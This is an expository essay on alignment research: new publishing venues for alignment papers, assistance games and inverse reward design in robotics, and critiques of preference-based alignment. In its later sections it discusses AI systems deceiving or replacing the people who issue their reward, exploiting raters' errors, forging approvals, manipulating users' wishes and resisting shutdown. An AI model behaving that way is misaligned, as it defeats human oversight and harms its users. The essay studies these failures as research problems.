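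Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory influenced MIRI's, had a similar experience in cryptography. As an intern at an industrial laboratory, he found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic building block. He spent a month or two writing it up with help from a former professor and submitted it to a top conference. The reviewers' comments were so short and so far from the main idea that he could not tell what to change. His mentor was not surprised and asked where they should submit it next. Dai decided to give up on academic publishing and preferred posting ideas to mailing lists, where people who understood them replied quickly.

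Others defended the academic route. One person replied that in many fields nearly everyone doing serious work is a published academic, so publishing is how you get experts to take you seriously. A reader whose experience had been more pleasant said that studying what journals want is hard but makes a paper stronger. Dai agreed that peer review helps universities decide whom to promote and outsiders identify experts, but thought that experts could judge a paper for themselves.

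Both stories come from people who gave up on a paper, and authors who get published easily have less reason to tell theirs. Still, Dai's paper was on ordinary cryptography, which shows that reviewers can miss the point of a submission that has nothing to do with AI safety. Armstrong later got his paper on interruptible agents into UAI, so his trouble with the journals seems to have come from a poor fit between paper and reviewers.

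For many safety researchers, discussion on forums replaced peer review. The founders of the Alignment Forum, which opened less than a month before MIRI announced its policy, wrote that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that the internet now made an online forum more promising (quoted in Pablo, 2022). Its 50 to 100 members were mostly researchers at places such as MIRI, Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI. When the founders asked 34 invitees what they wanted to read, theory typical of MIRI or Berkeley was rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5. These readers understood why MIRI's questions mattered, but their approval could not assure anyone outside the group that an answer was correct.

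### Venues built for this work

In 2024 the organizers of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, tried to combine a forum's readership with a journal's peer review. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that about 120 people attended the conference in Berkeley and that the organizers published nine papers from it. Publication took about eight months, which they called "silly". The organizers had assigned each author two papers to review at random, so people often reviewed work they knew little about. But they received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and they thought the overall quality was good.

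For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, they paid reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper got another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own and describes what the paper does, where it is weak and who might want to read it. *An alignment journal features and policies* puts the total cost at about $850 a paper. Initial reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' responses. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the reviewer abstracts.

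One of the ODYSSEY papers comes close to what Soares thought nobody would publish. In it, Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, studies updateless decision theory, under which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. He proves that in certain fair problems, such an agent never strictly prefers to replace its own way of deciding, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A problem is unfair if it penalizes agents for something other than their decisions.

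In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warned that the proofs might seem "anticlimactic" to anyone expecting new mathematics, and that the theorems depend on strong assumptions. He described the contribution as "conceptual clarification through formalization". A conference reviewer could have cited the same points as grounds for rejection.

The organizers then founded a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, and announced it in 2026. They began inviting selected authors in September and planned to open it to everyone in October. A submission has to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors want more negative results, including impossibility theorems and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the authors can state. *Corrigibility*, which has short proofs and offers no solution, would meet that description.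 The editors decline without review any research agenda that lacks a strong technical contribution.

The senior editors include Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the assistance game papers, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate whose draft divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. The board also includes a Stanford reinforcement learning professor and a theoretical neuroscientist, so it draws members from well beyond the forum's old membership.

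The organizers planned to pay reviewers more than ILIAD had. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would also earn $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished one week early, would earn $600. An excellent review finished two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders admit that other academics might see this as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. The journal also has to persuade universities that its approval counts, and for now its reputation rests on its editors.

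### Acceptance when agents write papers

These venues appeared as acceptance elsewhere was becoming harder to interpret. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) reports that a coding agent, given a few starting papers and a generic outline of the research process, produced a plausible workshop submission after a few hours of computing. Reputable conferences have accepted papers produced by other people's more elaborate systems. NeurIPS received about 40,000 submissions in 2026, twice as many as the year before. Readers of a workshop paper can no longer assume that somebody thought about the problem for weeks, as they could with one from MIRI in 2016.

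For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation, for less than a dollar a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, summarized by the Alignment Journal founders, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantages in finding technical errors, raising points nobody had considered and suggesting better presentation. The AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that the AI had changed their evaluation.

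A reviewer of this kind might well have found the gaps in the proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* before MIRI released it. It would have been less help with *Inductive Coherence*, because the reviewers had missed that paper's point. Raffel suggests a conference that accepts no submissions and instead invites people whose work from the past year or so has proved influential. Its organizers would not have to guess a paper's importance in advance, but they could never invite anyone for a theory that stayed inside an institute.

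## How robotics and cooperative AI research took up assistance games

Unlike most of MIRI's work after 2018, the Berkeley game was public, and it soon had successors in robotics, game theory and machine learning. Many came from Berkeley, but roboticists elsewhere were already working on a very similar problem.

### A problem roboticists already had

Some disabled people eat with the help of a robot arm that they steer with a joystick. The joystick controls only a few of the arm's movements at a time, so bringing the fork to a piece of food takes a while. The robot could do much of the steering if it could identify which piece the person wanted. Most systems began to help only once they could predict the goal with confidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a feeding task, where the system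 took 29.4 seconds on average to reach a confident prediction and helped only 31% of the time.

Their alternative was a POMDP with the user's goal as the hidden state. A robot that is unsure which bite the user wants can still turn the fork the right way and move towards all of them. Users ate faster and used the joystick less than with the older method, and they preferred the new one for feeding, though not for a simpler grasping task. In another experiment, a person wrapped gifts while a robot stamped boxes on the same table. The person spent less time idle and collided with the robot less, but the total time did not clearly improve.

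Javdani and colleagues had published a version in 2015, a year before the Berkeley game, to help disabled users and people who operate robots remotely. Like Fern and colleagues, they assumed that the user doesn't react to the robot. The Berkeley researchers dropped that assumption, and roboticists could see this as a natural next step regardless of their views on superintelligence.

Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games, is a roboticist. Her 2017 overview, *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes all interaction between a person and a robot as a two-player game in which the players may not know each other's reward functions. Solving the whole game is intractable, so her group used approximations. A self-driving car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles may never manage to merge, so her group's car predicted how a driver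 would respond to it. At a junction, it sometimes backed up a little to let the other driver go first. Dragan also treated demonstrations, physical corrections, orders and written reward functions as evidence of what a person wants. The overview covers work on how a robot should hand someone a mug, and it presents the off-switch result as a reason for robots to accept human oversight.

### Treating a reward function as evidence

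One of the group's next papers, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), returned to the problem that had motivated the game, that people write bad reward functions. The paper, which NeurIPS accepted, describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice tests it on grass and dirt but never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives lava no sensible score, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

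The researchers had the robot treat Alice's function as a clue to what she wants, and read it in the light of the places where she tested it. They assumed that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the test environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, w\* is the set she really has in mind, and M̃ is the test environment. φ(ξ) gives the feature totals of the path ξ that a robot following w̃ would take there, and β measures how good a designer the robot thinks she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible w\*. In an environment without lava, every weight for lava leads to the same behaviour, so the robot remains uncertain about lava after seeing Alice's function.

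A robot can be uncertain about the value of lava and still drive through it. Suppose the short route crosses two squares of lava, the detour loses 1 point, and the robot thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or +5. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot plan for the worst case instead, so it counts the crossing as −10 and takes the detour.

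In simulated grid worlds, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took its reward literally. It did so even in a harder version where it had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings per square, and the designer had fitted the reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Every method did worse when the reward was based on a terrain classifier's output instead of the readings themselves. The researchers also noted that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid a giant pot of gold, and that the method fails if the robot's prior leaves out anything close to the true reward. Objections to the off-switch game also focused on whether the prior includes something close to the true reward.

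### Robots that expect to be taught

The solution to the 2016 game required a perfectly rational human who had agreed on a plan with the robot in advance. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced this human with a noisily rational one, based on models from cognitive science. This human chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best result the pair can expect after that action, given what the robot believes, and β now measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the human's actions. Q and the robot's interpretation therefore depend on each other, so the researchers solved for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

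They tested this in a simulated kitchen with four recipes, where the robot starts with no idea which one the human wants.

| Simulated human | Right dish when the human acts as an expert and the robot runs IRL | Right dish when the human teaches and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Very unreliable (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

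*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* won one of the Blue Sky Awards at a 2017 robotics symposium. In a short piece with the same title, Fisac compared a good robot collaborator to a keen apprentice. The US Navy, the US Air Force and Berkeley's centre helped fund the work. The paper connected the near-term problem of robots that misread their users with the long-term problem of advanced AI, and predicted that progress on the first would help with the second.

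Two Berkeley researchers soon questioned whether robots should expect people to teach them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses them equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot thinks both answers equally likely and sees someone stay on the pavement. A robot that expects no teaching lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that expects teaching lowers it to 0. The second robot would be certain but wrong if grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

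Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff. A teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher when paired with a literal-minded robot, because teaching is by definition an improvement for that robot. The literal-minded robot is also the best partner for a non-teacher, so a robot that expects teaching cannot do better with that person. Mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher therefore never gives a lower payoff than the opposite mistake.

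They then used demonstrations from 60 people on grids with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. The researchers who collected the data had told some participants that another person would learn from what they did. As the theorem predicts, the worst pairing was a robot that expected teaching and a person who wasn't teaching. But the robot that did not expect teaching also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person did not help. They warned designers against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the equally hard problem of specifying how a human behaves.

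Elle Lazarski and Fisac, now at Princeton, answered in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot which expects no teaching may be impossible to correct. Their human and robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. One possible goal needs two more blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Let b be the robot's probability for the goal with two side blocks. The human adds a block at the side. Someone with that goal had to do this, and someone with the other goal would do it half the time, so the robot's new probability is

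b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, it rises only to 1/3. The robot then puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape, and the human could not have prevented this with a different move. A robot that expects the human to teach it reasons that someone with the other goal would have placed the block on top, since they would lose nothing by doing so. It therefore becomes certain of the human's goal after one move.

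Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally if every goal has its own signal and signaling doesn't reduce the reward. Computing the solution then takes no longer than if the robot knew the goal. They tested this only in simulation, and Milli and Dragan's objection applies to the same example. A person who wants the other shape and isn't thinking about signals will put the block at the side half the time, and the robot will then be certain of the wrong goal. "Corrigible" means less here than it did for MIRI, because the human can correct which goal the robot picks from its list but can't add the right goal if it's missing.

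### Several people and several purposes

In an assistance game with one human, nobody gains by lying. A robot that serves several people has to combine their preferences, and then a person can gain by lying. Suppose a robot sets a room to the average of the temperatures two people ask for. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22, so if both are honest, the robot sets the room to 20. If the second person asks for 26 instead, the robot sets it to 22, which is what that person wanted.

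*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an ICML workshop paper, connected this with Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. Suppose people care mostly about what the robot does later and little about the demonstrations they give. Then no rule for learning from them gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do, except in the trivial cases where the robot can choose between only two outcomes or one person decides. The paper also applied Gibbard's 1978 theorem, which covers rules that involve chance. In a small simulation with two people, an honest demonstration was best when they liked similar things, but when they liked different things, a program found a misleading demonstration that gave one of them a better result.

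The researchers discouraged lying by making people bear its consequences. In their other model, people take turns controlling the robot and receive the rewards of what they do with it, while the robot watches and decides when to take over. Anyone who pretends to prefer the wrong option receives that option's rewards until the robot takes over. For this setting, the researchers built a mechanism that gives people reason to reveal their full preferences and comes fairly close to the best total reward.

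Researchers outside Berkeley used assistance games for their own purposes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, ICML 2022) studies a learner that helps a person through a maze by unlocking doors, without knowing where the person wants to go. The learner commits to its policy first, so it effectively designs the maze and can choose one in which the person's route reveals a lot about their goal. The paper belongs to cooperative AI, the study of agents that work with people or other agents, and mentions safety only in passing.

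In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the model further. They noted that researchers had used assistance games "almost exclusively for humans teaching robots", and wanted an AI that teaches humans to fly racing drones. The hidden variable is the learner's skill. The learner wants a good lap now, while the coach's reward is how well the learner would fly alone, so the two no longer share a reward. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches.

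### Building houses in Minecraft

Until 2025, most solved assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Larger ones seemed out of reach to researchers because planning under uncertainty is computationally intractable in general, and because an assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated human may be no use to real people. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) had shown that when a robot's model of its human ignored the fact that the person was still learning, the result was sometimes worse than having no robot at all.

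Cassidy Laidlaw and seven Berkeley colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, took on both difficulties in *AssistanceZero*, which ICML published in 2025. They had a human player and an assistant build a house together in the game Minecraft, with only the human able to see the plan. The building grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and there are ten types of block, counting air. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the grid and lose 1 point for each wrong one. The assistant can choose among more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant can help dig out the foundation with almost no knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know a lot about the plan to help with decorations.

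Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan places most of its early blocks wrong, and the shared score also changes with the human's moves, so the reward signal is very noisy. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own moves, which helped a little. They noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting.

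They did much better by adapting AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. AlphaZero simulates sequences of moves in a search tree and uses a neural network to decide which ones to explore. The search has to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. The new network therefore has four outputs, called heads:

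- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each cell of the grid, a probability for each type of block.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The search uses the last two to fill in what the assistant cannot see. During training, the program stores which house it selected for each game, so it can correct the goal head's guesses afterwards. The assistants had the following results on new houses in simulation, with a human model that imitates recorded players.

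| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | |
| PPO, best of four versions | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The assistant did equally well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computing during the game.

The choice of human model also mattered. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine of which included an experienced player as a helper, and compared eight models of human behavior. Prediction error in the next table is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did.

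| Human model | Prediction error, building alone | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

Human models trained only to build well were much too fast and predicted people badly. Models trained only to imitate people predicted them best, but small errors accumulated and the models fell behind. piKL combines the two approaches by searching for good moves while staying close to what people do. Assistants trained with piKL also worked best with the other human models, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their final assistant.

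In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

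### Learning together, with guarantees

AssistanceZero came with no proof that it finds a good solution. A year later, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provided guarantees for a simpler game. In each round of this game, the human sees a preference θ, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. Even with ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies.

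The problem becomes manageable because it has diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is in effect a menu with one response for each human action, and the human picks the item that best suits θ. Adding an item to a short menu helps at least as much as adding it to a longer version of that menu. Mathematicians call this property submodularity and have good approximation methods for problems that have it. Both players are also learning at once, which makes the problem harder. The researchers address this by having the human rarely change strategy, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

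Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two share a codebook at the start, the shortfall grows only as √T. Leaving out constants, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is then about 0.01 instead of 0.1. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized programs could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and few complexity theorists believe they can.

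The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, so that it cannot react to what the assistant does, and the assistant sees the reward after every round. Someone therefore has to report how well each round went, which makes this game more like training on human feedback than the 2016 game, where the robot never sees the reward.

### Assistance games against training on human feedback

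Chatbot developers usually take a model trained on a large amount of text and fine-tune it to imitate good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward learning in which the reward model is fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Laidlaw and colleagues object that raters can be fooled, so the training can reward a model for seeming helpful. They also object that raters judge one answer at a time, so a model has little reason to ask a question that would help only later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal was met, so a model gains nothing by fooling the person, and asking a good question can be worthwhile even if it helps only later.

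The AssistanceZero experiment has no full RLHF baseline because it is hard to judge whether one move in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, is better than another. The researchers compared AssistanceZero with imitation, the stage before RLHF, and the imitation-trained assistant had only about nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, whose developers have far more data.

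Assistance games also require a model of how people behave and a list of what they might want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that a slightly wrong model of someone's reward can lead an assistant to do direct harm. It proposes training the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, their ability to bring about changes they want, so it doesn't have to guess what they want. This method increases empowerment in people, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had considered penalizing it in robots. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share.

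Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how their method could replace RLHF. Chat messages would be the actions, and written descriptions of tasks would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task got done. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, giving the assistant an incentive to fix bugs the user hasn't noticed. The plan relies on a judge that the assistant cannot fool, so it could bring back part of the problem with human raters.

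### What reached deployed systems

The safety aim has mostly stayed with Berkeley researchers and people who trained there. Hadfield-Menell, Fickinger, Laidlaw and Fisac all present their work as a step towards AI that pursues what people want, and Laidlaw and colleagues cite Russell's argument that assistance games could be the core of a method for controlling superintelligent AI. The work from Carnegie Mellon, Oslo and Pennsylvania aims at better robots, partners and coaches. This selection is too small to show the proportions in the whole literature. But when even the safety-minded researchers tested with people, they measured how well a robot inferred goals, how much effort it saved and how helpful people found it, not whether it would let someone overrule it about its objective.

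No large laboratory has reported training a deployed model by solving an assistance game, though laboratories do not publish everything. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more typical method. Beam's developers used demonstrations and then reinforcement learning to teach the model to be safe, accurate and helpful and to follow instructions. They scored the results with automatic checks, a judge that applied written rubrics, and reward models calibrated to human judgments. In some tasks the model worked with a user over several turns, one of the situations assistance games were designed for, but the developers still based the reward on judgments of the model's work.

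## Whether the published theories left out the hardest problems

Researchers have taken the 2016 assistance game as far as a helper that builds houses in Minecraft. MIRI's staff doubted that work of this kind would ever reach the difficulties that matter most. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that nearly all AI safety researchers pick problems on which they "can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". He was complaining about the whole field. Applied to assistance games and causal incentive analysis, his complaint becomes an argument with three claims:

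1. Some problems are central to aligning very capable AI.
2. The published theories assume those problems away.
3. The assumptions helped the papers get published.

### What the theories take for granted

The robot in an assistance game starts with a family of possible reward functions and a prior over them. The game assumes that the human's true reward is in the family and that the prior is right. This skips value specification, the problem of writing down what people want, or at least a list that is sure to include it. MIRI raised this problem when it objected that a fully updated robot stops deferring, but the problem also arises in ordinary tasks. Suppose a cooking robot's list contains only a sandwich and tomato soup, and its user wants a tomato salad. The user starts with tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, so the robot becomes certain of soup. It stays certain whatever the user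 does next, because salad isn't on the list.

The family may also represent preferences in the wrong way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary reward function scores only the present state and action, so it can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the designer included past promises in the state.

The robot also needs a model of human error. The most common one is the noisily rational human, who chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee nine times out of ten. If β is 1, tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than coffee to them. If β is −1, they reliably act against their own preferences, and coffee is worth 2.2 more. Both hypotheses predict the same choices, however long the robot watches. The second is implausible, but designers have to rule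 it out because the data can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem either.

In Yudkowsky's less exotic version, people who rate an AI's answers make predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors. For example, if raters tend to trust confident answers, a system that maximizes their ratings will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

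The published theories also assume a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. In the 2016 game, the human's moves always come from the human, and the robot can influence them only through the state that both players see. MIRI's work on embedded agency started from the observation that real systems have no such boundary. For example, an office assistant might ask for approval by email and run a script that accidentally answers its own requests. The game cannot represent an approval that the robot produced, so the robot would treat it as evidence of what its user wants.

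Yudkowsky lists a deliberate form of this failure, in which a system earns a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who issue it. The assistance game has an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning here because the robot's objective is the human's actual reward, so the robot gains nothing from an approval it knows is forged. But to recognize a forgery, it needs a model of where the approval came from, and the standard game doesn't include one.

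Causal incentive analysis depends on a graph that the analyst supplies, whose variables are the analyst's concepts. Suppose a recommender's designers use a path-specific objective to protect users' political opinions, and the recommender learns that it can get more clicks by changing which friends a user talks to. Friendships are not among the protected variables, so the incentive to change them remains, and if the graph has no node for friendships, nobody who reads it will notice that incentive.

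The hidden problem here is ontology change, a shift in the concepts a system uses as it learns. In July 2022 Soares imagined researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex and keep up fairly well through the primates. Then humans invent language and abstract ideas, and the researchers' tools help little in decoding thoughts about topology. Soares was criticizing a proposal for reading out what an AI knows, but the example also applies to causal diagrams. A node labelled "user's opinions" may stop matching anything in the system's model of its users.

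Finally, both theories describe agents that optimize the stated objective. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive refers to every optimal policy, and the solution to an assistance game is the best pair of policies. Developers, however, have a network that did well in training. In 2018 Nate Soares argued that training a large system to optimize for X should not be expected to produce a system that internally optimizes for X. His example was that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans use birth control.

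A recommender trained on click data might learn to provoke anger. If its engineers then retrain it on the redesigned objective, the diagram will no longer show an incentive to influence opinions, but the system may still provoke people wherever the new training doesn't happen to penalize it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. Assistance games address where to aim, which by his account is the easier problem.

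### Simplification and its repair

The obvious reply is that theory has to start somewhere, and researchers have since relaxed most of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Problem it hides | Later work that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's prior covers the true reward | Value specification | Inverse reward design (2017) treats a written reward function as evidence, not as the truth |
| The robot knows how people err | Value specification | AssistanceZero (2025) fits its human models to recordings of players |
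| Agent and environment are separate | Embeddedness | Reflective oracles (2016) let agents model each other; *Discovering Agents* (2023) looks for the boundary |
| The analyst has the causal graph | Ontology change | Theorems from 2024 and 2025 show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of their world |
| The system optimizes the objective | Goals that arise in training | Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the power-seeking theorems to decision-makers that are not optimal |

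These repairs are partial because each paper relaxes one assumption and keeps most of the others. Inverse reward design still depends on a good prior, and a proof that an agent contains a world model doesn't show how to find the variables a designer cares about.

Another revision, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), objects that the robot in an earlier game-theoretic version of the assistance problem never learns the human's preferences. Like Benavoli and colleagues, it has the robot learn from preferences the human sends, and shows that the human then has no reason to lie. It also recasts the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which every act comes with an instruction about shutting down.

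MIRI's theories also make strong assumptions. Logical inductors have unlimited time and a theorem prover that never makes a mistake, and agents that use reflective oracles consult a device nobody can build. Reflective oracles did settle one part of embeddedness, how agents can predict each other, but neither theory explains where an agent's goals come from or what training does to them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off and had not found one. MIRI's published mathematics therefore left out the hardest problems too, but MIRI named them and treated them as its subject, whereas a reader of the 2016 assistance game paper could easily miss them.

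### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection that would remain even with better simplifications. They doubt that satisfying someone's preferences is the right goal for an AI system. If they are right, a robot that solved an assistance game perfectly could still be pursuing the wrong goal.

One reason is that people's preferences are incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think neither option is better without thinking the two are equal. If the options were equal, adding a hundred dollars to one would settle the choice, and often it wouldn't. A reward function gives each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or rank them as equal.

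Preferences also change. The 2019 paper by Chan and others handles one kind of change, in which people discover tastes they already have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more concerned with changes that don't reveal existing tastes. A person may take up an art to come to appreciate it, or may adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment and stop wanting anything better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system helps form what people want. If so, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a system respects them, because a system that has shaped their wishes can also leave them satisfied.

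In the 2016 game, the human's preferences, θ, never change. The game therefore cannot represent the harm done by a robot that persuades its user to want less. The causal researchers could at least draw this problem, because their recommender diagram has a node for influenced opinions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which leaves hard choices to the person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. It also doesn't assume it knows for certain what the person wants, an idea for which they cite the 2016 assistance game paper. They think reward functions are adequate for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or helping with maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against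 another. Recipes and Minecraft houses are such tasks, so the experiments on assistance games don't test the cases they worry about.

They also argue that current practice is closer to their view than its vocabulary suggests. Someone who compares two chatbot answers for a developer is usually judging which one better meets a standard such as helpfulness or honesty, rather than reporting what they personally want.

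MIRI's work is open to the same criticism, because *Corrigibility* also represents goals as utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that does whatever its current instructions reward but adds up its reward across all the instructions it receives, so it gains by persuading its user to ask for easier things. They see shutdown as a special case in which the assistant is switched to a context that never gives reward. Building on Thornley's work, they suggest giving the agent complete preferences among outcomes that share the same schedule of instructions and no preference between schedules. Such an agent would work well within each task and have no steady reason to influence which task comes next. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

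The two published theories are not unusual in relying on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that the majority never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026), most widely deployed AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences also follows their values. The causal theory depends on preferences less, since an analyst can apply it to any objective.

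### Dewey's doubts

This matters for the argument only if the neglected problems are central. In 2017 Dewey, who had studied MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy's review, explained why he doubted that the problems in MIRI's agent theory, such as logical uncertainty and decision theory, were central. He thought the best case for them was roughly that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is running, and that designers who have no satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, when even small ones could be catastrophic. On this view, basic science like Faraday's and Turing's is the way to avoid unforeseen errors.

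Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's view that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying. He mainly doubted whether the answers would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design one, though AIXI had been available for years. He thought that even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the description might not help explain how the network works or fails.

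He also thought it was more promising to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with them when it is unsure. He relied on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a rough understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system that starts with roughly the right idea will ask questions and avoid manipulating anyone, and so move closer to what people want.

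Dewey gave MIRI's programme about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%. He still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, because hardly anyone else would do the work and he thought a 10% chance was worth some money.

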